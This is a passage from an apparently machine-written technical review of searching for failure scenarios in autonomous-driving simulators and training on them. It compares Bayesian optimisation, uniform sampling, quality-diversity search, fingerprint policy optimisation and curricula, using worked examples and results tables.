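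The best evidence comes from Awasthi and colleagues, who tested a planner with two known kinds of failure. Five of ten greedy searches missed one kind when scored by sideways displacement, and two of ten missed one when scored by whether the solver succeeded. Random draws would almost always have found both, so a greedy Bayesian search can find fewer kinds of failure than random sampling, at least when neither kind is very rare.

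### Retraining on the scenarios found

Two of these groups also trained their driving policies on the scenarios they had found. Hanselmann and colleagues collected about 300 KING collisions that the expert could avoid, kept a fifth for testing, and used the expert's driving in the rest as training data. Before this training, the policy collided in every held-out scenario. More training on ordinary driving alone reduced its collision rate in them to 57%, and training on a mixture of ordinary and KING scenarios reduced it to 29%.

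The mixture also cut the collision rate from 17.5% to 8.1% on 82 hand-written routes through busy junctions. Training on ordinary driving alone gave a rate of 19.5%. Training only on KING scenarios gave the lowest rate, 6.1%, but the policy completed less of each route and had a lower overall driving score than with the mixture. This is good evidence that hard scenarios can improve a policy. It doesn't show that the choice of search method matters, because no version of the policy was trained on collisions from random search or Bayesian optimisation.

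Ramakrishna and colleagues added 50 high-risk scenes from random neighbourhood search to their training data. The retrained controller committed violations in 6 of 80 test scenes, compared with 11 for the original, and it still ran red lights. The difference in violations is too small to rule out chance.

### Other targeted samplers

Two tests of other targeted samplers also show that finding more failures doesn't always mean better coverage. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) used Scenic and VerifAI to look for ways one hostile car could make others crash while staying safe itself. They compared VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler with a driver trained by reinforcement learning, using 1,000 samples in each of four repeats.

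| Scenario and method | Failures | Discrepancy | Dispersion | Seconds per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane platoon, cross-entropy | 528 | 0.111 | 0.954 | 3.6 |
| Single-lane platoon, reinforcement learning | 104 | 0.094 | 0.903 | 7.3 |
| Multi-lane highway, cross-entropy | 118 | 0.092 | 0.852 | 2.2 |
| Multi-lane highway, reinforcement learning | 155 | 0.147 | 0.830 | 7.2 |

In the platoon, cross-entropy found five times as many failures as reinforcement learning but covered the space slightly less well on both measures, discrepancy and dispersion. On the highway, reinforcement learning found more failures and had worse discrepancy but slightly better dispersion. The differences in coverage are mostly small. The comparison doesn't include uniform sampling or Bayesian optimisation, so it doesn't show how much variety either method lost by aiming at failures.

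Huang and colleagues included random search when they tested CaDRE. In three recorded scenes, they changed the steering and acceleration of one nearby car at a time. Each method used the same number of samples, and the table gives averages over five cars per scene.

| Scene | Coverage, random | Coverage, CMA-ES | Coverage, CaDRE | Quality-diversity score, random | Quality-diversity score, CMA-ES | Quality-diversity score, CaDRE |
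|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn across traffic | 14% | 18% | 57% | 285 | 489 | 1,884 |
| Fast lane change | 16% | 16% | 54% | 209 | 347 | 1,375 |
| U-turn | 19% | 23% | 54% | 320 | 502 | 1,699 |

CMA-ES covered at least as much of the grid as random search, even though it looks for a single best scenario. This is probably because random search draws a new steering change at every time step. Over 100 steps, the average size of those changes is almost always close to half the maximum. If the grid's ten steering divisions cover the whole permitted range, nearly all the random samples fall in the middle two, so random search can reach only about a fifth of the cells.

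Uniform sampling of many parameters can therefore produce a narrow range of behaviour, although in the two-parameter cut-in example it covers the gaps and closing speeds evenly.

Coverage counts every filled cell, whether or not its scenario ends in a crash. The quality-diversity score is more informative because a collision with the ego vehicle scores 1 and a miss by $d$ metres scores only $e^{-d}$. If $d$ is the distance between the cars' centres, a miss at 2 m adds 0.14, so the score is roughly the number of cells with a collision. By that measure, CaDRE found about five to seven times as many kinds of collision as random search. However, the ego vehicle followed a crude rule that made it react only to cars within 5 m ahead, and the study did not test Bayesian optimisation.

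*Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, found that a better model for predicting failures can increase both the number and the variety of failures found. It used a neural network to predict which parking tasks a learned driver would fail, and a genetic algorithm to look for the tasks with the highest predicted chance of failure. Over 50 searches, a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number, found 19.1 failures on average, compared with 15.0 for an ordinary network. The failures it found covered 76% of the possible outcome clusters, compared with 43% for the ordinary network.

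The starting conditions were about equally varied with both networks, so the extra variety was in how the parking attempts failed. Perhaps the random weights stopped the genetic algorithm from settling on one prediction, but the thesis doesn't test this. Montero González also chose the Bayesian network from ten candidates by how many failures each one found, while the ordinary network came from earlier work. The method isn't Bayesian optimisation, since the network doesn't learn from each new simulation, and the thesis has no comparison with random sampling.

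*SimFusion* (2026), which combines simulators with different levels of detail, also reports gains in speed and variety. Its method needed 62 seconds per confirmed failure, compared with 99 for a search guided by a learned model, and covered 94% of the failure space on average. But the model-guided search had higher entropy in one emergency-braking scenario.

### Ways to restore variety

A tester can make a Bayesian search explore more. Awasthi and colleagues report that Thompson sampling missed no kinds of failure, although it needed more simulations on average. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes a search that aims to reduce uncertainty, locate the edges of the failure regions, and sample likely failures within them. Its exploration rule initially gives extra weight to scenarios that are common in traffic, then gradually removes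 that weight.

A sampler that explores more uses more runs on scenarios that pass, and it finds an isolated fault only by covering the space finely. In the earlier cut-in calculation, the sampler never chooses 61 m next, however large $\kappa$ is, because the predicted score at 5 m is both worse and more uncertain. A grid with steps of 2 m and 2 m/s is sure to hit the 60-metre fault without a model, but it takes about 250 runs.

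Another remedy is to forbid results that are too similar. *Discovering Many Diverse Solutions with Bayesian Optimization* (2022) introduces ROBOT, which searches for several good solutions that are all at least a distance $\tau$ apart. The paper tests ROBOT on problems ranging from reinforcement learning to molecule design and reports little loss of efficiency compared with searching for one solution. But *Expected Diverse Utility (EDU)* (2024), which proposes a rival method, reports that ROBOT found only one of four good regions in a two-parameter test problem.

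The cut-in shows how both results are possible. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the two worst scenarios whose gaps differ by at least 10 m have gaps of 5 m and 60 to 62 m, so a minimum-distance rule gives the search the right goal. However, the Gaussian process still predicts a safe margin at 61 m, so the search is more likely to try 15 m next. The rule prevents repetition, but the model still has to predict where the next kind of failure is.

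Restarting the search in a new place works if scores fall gradually towards each kind of failure, because each restart can follow a different slope. *Dynasto* found about 22% more clusters when it also varied the starting conditions, and choosing these at random worked about as well as using a genetic algorithm. Restarts don't help much with the 60-metre fault, because there is no slope to follow. Each restart also uses runs to explore the area around its new starting point.

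VerifAI's *multi-armed bandit* sampler keeps returning to neglected parts of the range. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, developed it from the toolkit's cross-entropy sampler, which divides each parameter's range into equal buckets. After $t$ runs, the bandit sampler gives bucket $j$ the value

$$Q_j = \hat{\mu}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_j}},$$

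where $\hat{\mu}_j$ is the share of runs in the bucket that failed and $T_j$ is the number of runs there. It chooses the bucket with the highest value for each parameter and draws uniformly within it.

Suppose 60 of 100 cut-ins had gaps of 5 to 25 m, and 18 of those 60 ended in collisions. That bucket has a value of $0.30 + 0.39 = 0.69$. A bucket from 45 to 65 m with ten runs and no failures has a value of 0.96, so the sampler draws from it next. At these settings, the sampler would keep choosing that bucket until the bucket had about 20 runs. One in ten draws from it has a gap between 60 and 62 m, and a run with such a gap fails if its closing speed is also above 8 m/s.

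In seven CARLA scenarios with 30 minutes each, the bandit sampler found more failures than Halton sampling and slightly fewer than cross-entropy. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues also claim a better balance between the number and diversity of failures, but their only evidence for diversity is a plot of the sampled points. The sampler treats each parameter separately, so it can't learn that short gaps are dangerous only at high closing speeds.

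Quality-diversity search, the method behind CaDRE, has the strongest evidence for restoring variety. It keeps the most dangerous scenario found for each cell of the grid and rewards filling empty cells. When progress stops, CaDRE restarts from a stored scenario, preferring those with many empty neighbours. This preference adds little. In the lane-change scene, one setting left the average quality-diversity score unchanged and another raised it by 7%. Without the preference, the score was still about six times that of random search, so most of the gain comes from keeping and filling the grid.

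The main drawback is the number of runs. Filling 57% of 4,000 cells takes at least 2,260 simulations, or about 38 hours at a minute each. Huang and colleagues used a lightweight simulator, which makes that many runs practical. A tester limited to 200 detailed simulations would need a much coarser grid. The tester also has to choose which behaviours to measure, and a grid based on impact angle and timing could put a braking error and a sensor fault in the same cell.

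### An equal-budget comparison

None of these studies compares the variety of failures found by Bayesian optimisation and uniform sampling with the same simulation budget. *DreamTest* offers a useful model for such a comparison. Xu and colleagues let every method submit 50 tests for simulation, repeated the experiment ten times, and ignored failures that were already in the policy's training log. Excluding those failures matters because some searches start from recorded failures and use much of their budget repeating them. Xu and colleagues describe Indago, the tool used in the Delft thesis, as one of these searches, so some of the failures in the thesis may be repeats of recorded ones.

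DreamTest uses a model learned from the training log to predict how a whole run will unfold. On a parking task from the same simulator as the thesis, its best version found 14.5 new failures in 50 tests, compared with 0.5 for random testing, and covered the most clusters for almost every $k$. Xu and colleagues also simulated the 50 tests ranked highest by a Gaussian process that used only the starting conditions, and found just 1.3 new failures. They fitted the Gaussian process once instead of updating it after every run, so this was not a test of Bayesian optimisation.

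A decisive test would give uniform sampling, Bayesian optimisation and a quality-diversity search the same total computing time, including any initial runs and model fitting. It would use a driving policy with several known faults, where the score declines gradually around some faults but not others. Researchers could then count the faults each method found instead of relying on clusters. If they also repaired each fault and reran the failures, they could see which had the same cause.

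The test would need many repeats. In the cut-in example, a search of 200 uniform runs misses the 60-metre fault 45% of the time. The miss rate rises to 85% for a Bayesian search that draws only 40 of its runs uniformly and never reaches the fault with the rest. An 80% chance of detecting even this large difference at the 5% significance level would require about 21 searches with each method. Awasthi and colleagues ran ten searches for each setting, and Mondelli and colleagues ran one for each starting position.

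## Can Bayesian optimisation choose better training conditions?

When developers find a new kind of failure, they can add it to the training scenarios, but this helps only if the learner encounters it often enough and can learn from it. Developers can use Bayesian optimisation to find scenarios where the current policy fails and then retrain on them, or to search directly for the training conditions that produce the best next policy.

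### Why rare events drop out of training

Reinforcement learners often use a *policy gradient* method. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, estimates which small changes to the policy would raise its average reward, makes those changes and runs another batch. If a situation arises in 1 of 10,000 natural episodes, the chance that a batch of 1,000 never includes it is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%, so about nine in ten updates are made without any data on it.

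Suppose that driving slightly faster earns one extra point per episode, but makes a 1-in-10,000 cut-in end in a crash with a 20,000-point penalty. The penalty averages two points per episode, so the slower policy is better. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, however, the faster policy looks better by one point per episode if there is no cut-in, and worse by 19 if there is exactly one. These estimates are correct on average, but common algorithms such as TRPO limit how far the policy can change in one update. About nine in ten batches contain no cut-in, so the policy takes about nine small steps towards driving faster for each correction. Because the correction's size is limited, it can't cancel those steps, and the policy gradually speeds up.

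Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2019), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the term *significant rare event* for a condition that has a low natural probability but such a large reward or penalty that it noticeably changes the policy's expected reward. With $Op(x)$ again for the natural distribution and $R(x, \pi)$ for the reward that policy $\pi$ earns in condition $x$, the expected reward is

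$$J(\pi) = \int_D R(x, \pi)\,Op(x)\,dx.$$

A condition can be a whole scenario or a single setting, such as the strength of the wind. If the penalty for the crash in the example were only 100 points, the average penalty would be 0.01 points per episode, and the faster policy would be better by this measure. Whether a collision is "significant" therefore depends on the penalty the developer chose.

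Uniform sampling relieves the shortage of rare events if they fill a reasonable share of the parameter space. Short-gap collisions make up 1 in 10,000 natural cut-ins but 1.8% of the parameter rectangle, so a uniform batch of 1,000 contains about 18 of them. A training method that beats natural sampling in the experiments may therefore still be no better than uniform sampling.

### Hard conditions and useful conditions

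At a closing speed of 10 m/s in the cut-in example, the ego vehicle needs 13.3 m to avoid a collision, so it crashes at gaps of 5 m and 12 m. If it reacted in 0.25 s instead of 0.5 s, it would need 10.8 m. It would still crash at 5 m but would slow down in time at 12 m.

The earlier search with the lower confidence bound chose 5 m, where the score is worst. That is a poor place to train. With this car's brakes, every attempt at 5 m ends in a crash, and if all crashes carry the same penalty, the algorithm has no way to tell quick reactions from slow ones. At 12 m, the attempts with quicker reactions escape the penalty, so the update shifts the policy towards them. (Scenarios that no policy can solve raise further problems, which a later section covers.)

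Finding failures means finding the condition $x$ with the lowest $R(x, \pi_n)$, where $\pi_n$ is the current policy. Useful training conditions are those that lead to the highest $J(\pi_{n+1})$ after the next update. Finding them takes more computation, because the only sure way to measure how a set of conditions affects the policy is to train on it and test the result.

### Choosing conditions for the next policy

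*Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2018) introduced ALOQ, an early method that doesn't use gradient-based training. ALOQ treats the policy as a short list of numbers and fits one Gaussian process to the reward as a function of both the policy and the condition. At each step, it uses Bayesian optimisation to pick a policy whose average reward might be high. It then uses *Bayesian quadrature*, a way of estimating an average from a Gaussian process, to pick the condition that would most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's average. If the predicted reward is very uncertain in a rare condition that could greatly reduce the reward, ALOQ will tend to run that condition next instead of waiting for it to come up by chance.

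Rewards change abruptly between a crash and a near miss, which a standard kernel represents badly. ALOQ therefore stretches and compresses the axes of the model so that the reward varies more evenly along them. At every step, it also reruns the policy that currently looks best, because a single estimate of its average could be wrong. But the method can't handle large neural networks, because every policy parameter is an input to the Gaussian process.

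Fingerprint policy optimisation, or FPO, keeps the policy gradient and uses Bayesian optimisation only to choose the training conditions. Let $q_v$ be the distribution from which the conditions for a batch come, with adjustable settings $v$. In the cut-in example, $v$ might be the share of training cut-ins with a gap below 15 m. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Choose $v$ for the next batch.
2. Run the current policy $\pi_n$ in conditions drawn from $q_v$.
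3. Update the policy with these episodes, which gives $\pi_{n+1}$.
4. Run $\pi_{n+1}$ in new episodes and estimate its expected reward $J(\pi_{n+1})$ under the natural distribution.
5. Add $v$, a summary of $\pi_n$ and the new expected reward to the data, and refit the Gaussian process.

The objective in the first step is

$$v_n = \arg\max_v J\bigl(\mathrm{Update}(\pi_n, v)\bigr).$$

For any candidate $v$, the Gaussian process predicts how good the policy will be after one update and gives an uncertainty for that prediction. An acquisition function, usually the upper confidence bound, then picks $v$. The upper confidence bound is used for maximising, as the lower confidence bound is for minimising. The Gaussian process gains one data point per update, however many episodes the update uses, so its computing time matters less than in a search that fits it after every simulation.

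#### The policy fingerprint

The best training mixture changes as the policy improves. A car that can't yet stay in its lane may learn little from dangerous cut-ins, but the same cut-ins could be very useful a thousand updates later. The Gaussian process therefore needs some information about the current policy as input, but the policy is a neural network with far too many parameters to use directly (more than 20,000 in one of the tasks below).

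Paul and colleagues replace the policy's parameters with a *fingerprint*. They fit a normal distribution to either the states the policy visits (the state fingerprint) or the actions it takes (the action fingerprint). For a driving policy, a state fingerprint might show that the car usually travels at 25 m/s and stays 40 m behind the car ahead. This leaves out almost everything about how the policy would respond to a cut-in, but it can distinguish a cautious early policy from a faster later one. Using only the number of updates as the fingerprint wasn't enough, because the model then treated all the variation in reward as noise.

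The kernel multiplies three similarities:

$$k = k_1(v, v')\;k_2(n, n')\;k_3(F, F'),$$

where $n$ is the number of updates so far and $F$ is the fingerprint. The last term uses the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose that two updates used similar mixtures at similar stages, each with a correlation of 0.9, but the policies behaved so differently that their fingerprints have a correlation of only 0.1. The product is 0.08, so the result of one update says almost nothing about the other.

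#### The accepted bias

FPO trains on events at frequencies that differ from their natural ones. If half the training episodes contain an event with a natural probability of 2%, the update improves the policy for a world in which the event happens half the time. Importance weights could in principle remove this bias, as they do when a tester estimates a failure rate. FPO doesn't use them, so its updates are somewhat biased, but its batches contain plenty of the rare event.

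Step 4 limits the damage because it evaluates every new policy under the natural distribution. If training with too many dangerous cut-ins makes a car drive very slowly on empty roads, its expected reward falls, and the Gaussian process predicts lower rewards for similar mixtures at that stage of training.

That step is also the main obstacle to using FPO for driving. If the condition has only a few possible values, FPO runs the policy with each one and weights the rewards by the values' natural probabilities. For a continuous condition, it uses numerical quadrature, which takes a weighted sum over selected values. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that this may not scale to many dimensions, but expect the number of conditions to be small in practice. For a scenario with ten parameters, even a coarse grid would take ten billion episodes after every update. The developer also has to know the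 natural distribution.

### Results on a cliff walker, a half cheetah and an ant

Paul and colleagues tested FPO on three simulated tasks, none of which involves driving. They trained each method from ten random starting points. The table gives the median expected reward of the final policies, with FPO using the upper confidence bound and the state fingerprint.

| Training conditions | Cliff walker | Half cheetah | Ant |
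|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by FPO | 442 | 5,464 | 674 |
| Distribution chosen at random for each update | 359 | 2,133 | 576 |
| Every condition, weighted by its natural probability | – | 2,796 | 273 |
| Natural, but learning only from extreme rewards (EPOpt) | 282 | 4,066 | −1,607 |
| Natural | −136 | 1,071 | −1,669 |

In the cliff walker, an agent moves along a line and earns more the further it goes, but if it steps off a cliff, it loses 5,000 points and the episode ends. The cliff's position varies between 1 and 2, and it is closer than 1.1 in only 1% of natural episodes. FPO trained the agent with the cliff closer on average than it naturally is. ALOQ reached a median of only 57, because even a network with 47 parameters was too large for it.

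The half cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. In 98% of natural episodes its target speed is 2, and in the other 2% it is 4, with a large bonus. The policy can't observe which target applies, so it has to find the best compromise. Under natural sampling, the runner settled at a speed of about 2 and missed the bonus. FPO raised the frequency of the rare target from 2% to about 50% at first and around 60% later. Its policies earned five times as much reward as those from natural sampling.

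FPO's advantage over the other methods is harder to interpret. The random baseline drew the probability of the rare target uniformly between 0 and 1 for each update, so it also averaged 50%, yet it earned less than half as much as FPO. Choosing the probability deliberately seems to have mattered here, but a constant 60% might have done just as well, and the results for constant settings cover only the ant. The acquisition function also made a large difference. With one based on information theory and the same fingerprint, FPO's median fell to 3,187, not far above the 2,796 for a method that ran both targets and weighted them by their natural probabilities.

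EPOpt, an earlier method, draws a natural batch of episodes and keeps only those with the most extreme rewards. It did well on the half cheetah, although it needed about five times as many samples as FPO. It failed almost completely on the ant. Discarding ordinary episodes can't help if the batch contains too few rare ones.

#### Uniform sampling caught up in the ant task

The ant, a four-legged robot, is the most useful of the three tasks for comparing Bayesian optimisation with uniform sampling. Exceeding a speed of 2 carries a 5% chance of damage, which greatly reduces the reward and ends the episode. Under natural sampling, the ant learned to exceed that speed after about 750 updates, and its expected reward fell sharply. FPO instead trained the ant with a damage probability of around 50%.

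The random baseline, which again drew the probability uniformly from 0 to 1, learned more slowly at first but eventually matched FPO. The interquartile ranges overlap heavily (491 to 713 for FPO and 460 to 640 for the baseline), and the final policies ran at almost the same speeds.

Paul and colleagues then fixed the damage probability at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% throughout training. All five settings also eventually performed about as well as FPO, again after a slower start. This task has only two conditions, damage or no damage at high speed, so a fixed 50% is uniform sampling. Bayesian optimisation therefore made learning faster here without producing a better final policy. A developer who can train for long enough, and who knows which rare event to include, might get most of the benefit by making the event common and keeping its frequency fixed.

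A fair comparison of speed also has to count all the episodes. FPO runs extra episodes after every update to measure the new policy, and a fixed schedule doesn't need these for training. They add little time when measurement is fast and there are only two conditions, but in a detailed driving simulator they could use up the time saved.

### Searching for driving failures and retraining on them

The driving studies mostly take the simpler approach of finding failures first and then training on them. *Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators* (Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek, 2019) used Bayesian optimisation to search CARLA for dangerous situations and then retrained the driving policy on them. The search minimised the distance between the ego vehicle and other road users. Comparing the policy before and after retraining can't show that Bayesian optimisation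 was needed, because any extra training might help, as might the same number of scenarios from a uniform sampler.

In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) worked at a much larger scale. They started from recorded city driving, changed the path of one nearby vehicle, and regenerated the ego vehicle's laser scans to match. For each scene, they used Bayesian optimisation to search for a path that made the ego vehicle's plan go wrong, with a limit of 75 runs. They fitted the initial model to the first 20 runs.

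In one comparison, Bayesian optimisation caused more collisions in fewer runs than two other search methods. With 75 runs per scene, it raised the collision rate of a planner called P3 from 8.5% to 28.5%. A random search with 100 runs reached 14.7%, and a genetic algorithm with 1,600 reached 23.3%. (The random search tried random changes and kept those that made the scene harder, so it wasn't uniform sampling.) The collision rate also depended on the score that guided the search. It was 13.5% when Wang and colleagues used the closest distance to the ego vehicle, the score from the CARLA study, and 32.0% when they used a score that combined collisions with departures from the human driver's path.

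P3 learns by imitation, so every new scene needs an example of good driving. AdvSim uses the human driver's route as that example and rejects any changed path that would hit an ego vehicle following the recorded route. Every scene in the training set therefore has at least one collision-free route.

#### What retraining changed

Wang and colleagues first trained P3 on ordinary recordings for 80,000 iterations, until it stopped improving. They then trained it for 10,000 more, either on AdvSim's scenes or on real scenes chosen because other vehicles could easily have got in the way. The table shows how often the planner collided within five seconds.

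| Further training | Original scenes | AdvSim scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| Real hard scenes | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| AdvSim scenes | 7.3% | 17.7% |

Training on AdvSim's scenes almost halved the collision rate in similar scenes and didn't make the planner worse in the original ones. But training on the real hard scenes achieved about three-quarters of that reduction without any search for failures. It also gave a slightly lower collision rate in the original scenes (7.0% rather than 7.3%), although the difference is only about one collision in the 409 validation scenes.

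The largest gain is also on scenes that the search had tailored to the original P3. In scenes that it had tailored to three other planners, retraining reduced P3's collision rate by about a fifth:

| Planner that the search targeted | P3 before retraining | P3 after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation learner | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| NMP | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| PLT | 13.1% | 10.8% |
| P3 itself | 32.0% | 17.7% |

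So the retrained planner had learned something that applied beyond its own weak points, but much less than the 17.7% figure suggests. A new search against it would show whether it had become harder to defeat or had only learned to handle the failures in its training set.

The test was *open-loop*. The planner received one second of sensor data and produced a five-second plan, which the simulator carried out without letting the planner revise it. The other vehicles didn't react either. A policy that replans several times a second might avoid many of these collisions, or cause new ones through a series of small errors.

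#### The missing uniform comparison

AdvSim's retraining experiment has no group of scenes with uniformly drawn changes. Wang and colleagues had already drawn about 200,000 random trajectories for each vehicle and removed the impossible ones to keep the changed paths realistic, so they could easily have trained on a random selection of the rest.

Giving both methods the same number of runs would help uniform sampling here. The search uses 75 runs on a scene to produce one difficult example. With the same 75 runs, a uniform sampler produces 75 different examples, each with the human driver's route as the correct answer. Most of them would be easy, but the planner would be trained on a much wider range of traffic. Before using the search, a developer would want to know whether training on one very hard example improves the planner more than training on 75 mixed ones.

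### Searching for a racing curriculum

A *curriculum* is a schedule that changes the mix of training scenarios as learning proceeds, typically from easy to hard. *Improving Environment Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Autonomous Racing* (Banerjee, Ray and Campbell, 2023) used Bayesian optimisation to choose a curriculum for a simple two-dimensional racing game with obstacles on the track.

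The group fixed four stages by hand, each with sharper bends and more obstacles than the last. Bayesian optimisation chose only the three epochs at which training moved to the next stage, and only within narrow limits. The second move, for example, had to come between epochs 330 and 450 of 1,000. The group had to train a complete policy to evaluate each schedule. They tried five initial schedules and 14 chosen by the search, which took 19 full training runs. FPO chooses its schedule during a single run, which would be a considerable advantage if training took days.

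They tested the final policies on 500 hard tracks, some with sharper bends and more obstacles than any stage of the training.

| Training | Average reward | Collisions per track | Share of time on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest setting only | 368 | 1.514 | 34.3% |
| Manual curriculum | 667 | 0.454 | 8.2% |
| Bayesian-optimised curriculum | 696 | 1.088 | 3.2% |

The optimised curriculum earned about 4% more reward than the manual one, but its policy hit obstacles more than twice as often. The reward function subtracts 50 points for each collision, so the extra collisions lowered the score by about 32 points per track. But the policy also covered 18 more track tiles on average, each worth about three points, which more than made up for the loss. This may be acceptable in a racing game, but it would be a serious failure in a road car. Bayesian optimisation does not prevent this, because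 it improves whatever score the developer supplies.

Even the gain in reward is uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues used one random seed for every method, so the results don't show how much the reward would vary if they repeated the training. They also picked the best of 19 schedules, which would usually look better than a typical one even if all 19 were equally good. The policy trained on the easiest setting used a different learning rate, which further complicates the comparison with it.

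They left out random curricula as a baseline because, in their experience, these did worse than the manual one. That is a reason not to use a single random schedule, but the fair comparison for the best of 19 searched schedules is the best of 19 random ones from the same ranges. Another useful baseline would be a policy trained throughout on bends and obstacles drawn uniformly from all four stages. Without either baseline, the study can't show that the search itself caused the improvement.

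### Adaptive training compared with uniform sampling

Some more recent work chooses training scenarios adaptively without Bayesian optimisation. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025) describes a system in which a random generator produces new scenarios throughout training, so the training never depends entirely on earlier ones. The algorithm estimates how much the policy could still learn from each scenario, replays those with the highest estimates more often, and makes random changes to them. It stores a changed scenario only if its estimate is higher than the lowest in the stored set.

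*Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) is closer to FPO in aim, since it looks for a good distribution of training scenarios, but it uses an evolutionary search. Three of its examples start from the same policy and end with the same test scenario, but use different training distributions. After training in the densest traffic with the smallest safety margins, the policy accepted a narrow gap and collided. After training in the sparsest traffic, it avoided the immediate conflict but swerved off the road. After training on the third distribution, it slowed earlier and completed the test. As the paper cautions, three examples can't establish which feature of the traffic made the difference, but they show that the most intense training doesn't necessarily produce the safest policy.

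*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct large-scale comparison with uniform sampling. The researchers trained policies in GPUDrive, a simulator that runs many traffic scenarios at once. One group trained on scenarios drawn uniformly, and another on scenarios that an algorithm prioritised by how much it estimated they would improve the policy.

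The adaptive curriculum reached a 99% success rate a billion steps before uniform sampling did and cut training time by 77%. The time saving matters because it accounts for the time spent choosing scenarios, which a count of simulation steps would leave out. The adaptive curriculum also beat simpler curricula based on fixed or changing features of the scenarios, except in one case at the largest scale. In a separate test with limited computing power, it improved sample efficiency by 67%.

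This is much stronger evidence for targeted training than a before-and-after test, because the comparison group also kept learning. The gain at 99% success is in speed, as it was for FPO in the ant task. A success rate that high leaves few failures to compare, and a driving policy that fails in 1% of scenarios could still handle the rarest ones badly. Koprulu and colleagues didn't test Bayesian optimisation, so their result supports choosing scenarios adaptively but doesn't show that a Gaussian process is a good way to choose them.

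## What an agent fails to learn from a narrow set of scenarios

Training a policy on hard cut-ins leaves fewer episodes for ordinary traffic. If a search keeps returning versions of the same cut-in, the policy also trains too little on other hard situations. Developers can easily overlook these gaps, because the policy will usually do well in a test made of hard cut-ins.

### Better in hard scenarios, worse on the road

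A learner raises its average reward over the scenarios it receives. If they come from a distribution $q(x)$, the learner maximises

$$\int_D R(x, \pi)\,q(x)\,dx,$$

while the developer usually cares about $J(\pi)$, which has the natural distribution $Op(x)$ in place of $q(x)$. The difference wouldn't matter if one policy could be best in every scenario and training always found it. But networks have a limited size, training stops early, and a policy often can't tell which situation it is in. When a car drifts towards the lane marking, the ego vehicle has to act before it is clear whether the car will cut in. If nearly every drifting car in training does cut in, the policy learns to brake hard each time. On a real road it will often brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

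Suppose that hard scenarios make up 1% of traffic. Policy A learned from natural traffic, and policy B mostly from hard scenarios.

| Policy | Failures in hard scenarios | Failures in easy scenarios | Failures in natural traffic | Failures in a test set that is half hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.5% | 0.545% | 2.75% |
| B | 2% | 1% | 1.01% | 1.5% |

Policy B fails 60% less often than A in hard scenarios, but nearly twice as often on the road. A developer relying on a test in which half the scenarios are hard would choose B, but B would fail less often on the road only if hard scenarios made up more than a seventh of traffic. These figures count all failures equally. If a failure in a hard scenario did more than 16.5 times as much harm as one in an easy scenario, B would do less harm overall.

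There are theoretical limits on how much a policy can lose when it moves from one distribution to another, but they are loose. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which trains a policy against a learned attacker. The paper proves, under some assumptions, that

$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{attack}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}]},$$

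where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the attacker strays from a model of ordinary traffic, $V_{\max}$ is the largest value any situation can have, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. With a common discount of 0.99, the factor in front of the square root is about $140\,V_{\max}$. The possible loss then exceeds $V_{\max}$ unless the divergence is below 0.00005, so only experiments can show how much a policy really loses.

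### Too little ordinary driving

A neural network uses the same weights for all its skills, so an update that improves emergency braking can make lane-keeping slightly worse. Training on ordinary episodes normally corrects this. Without those episodes, the errors build up, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

Suppose 990 of the 1,000 episodes in each batch are hard cut-ins, and the other ten come from 50 equally common kinds of ordinary driving. Any one kind, such as a turn at a quiet junction, is missing from about 82% of batches. Natural sampling similarly gives the learner too few rare events.

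An agent still practises some everyday skills in hard scenarios, since it has to keep the ego vehicle in its lane until the other car cuts in. It is more likely to forget skills that the hard scenarios never use. Forgetting may also lead to poor progress rather than crashes. The policy trained only on KING's collisions, for example, crashed least but completed less of each route.

### Many copies of one scenario

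A thousand training scenarios can contain much less information than their number suggests. If the changes they suggest to the policy all have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, $n$ scenarios reduce the noise in an update only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, 150 short-gap collisions are worth about two independent scenarios. With $\rho = 0.1$, they are worth about nine.

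In *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured the value of variety in training. They built a highway simulator with 24 types of scenario, such as a lane change with other cars ahead and behind in the target lane, and varied speeds, positions and the timing of other drivers' reactions. They then trained policies on different numbers of variations, keeping the total number of simulation steps the same. As they added variations, the pass rate and the distance covered soon stopped improving, but the safety measures kept getting better. A developer who looked only at the pass rate might therefore stop adding variations too early.

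The kind of variation also mattered. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on equal numbers of scenarios that varied the road, the other drivers' behaviour, or both.

| What varied in training | Scenarios passed | Collisions | Median closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road layout | 73.8% | 7.0% | 9.0 m |
| Other drivers' behaviour | 87.2% | 2.2% | 9.8 m |
| Both | 86.5% | 2.6% | 12.6 m |

Training with only the road varied led to about three times as many collisions as training with only the behaviour varied. This may understate how much varied roads would help other policies, because this policy chose from candidate paths that already followed the lanes, so it had little to learn about road layout.

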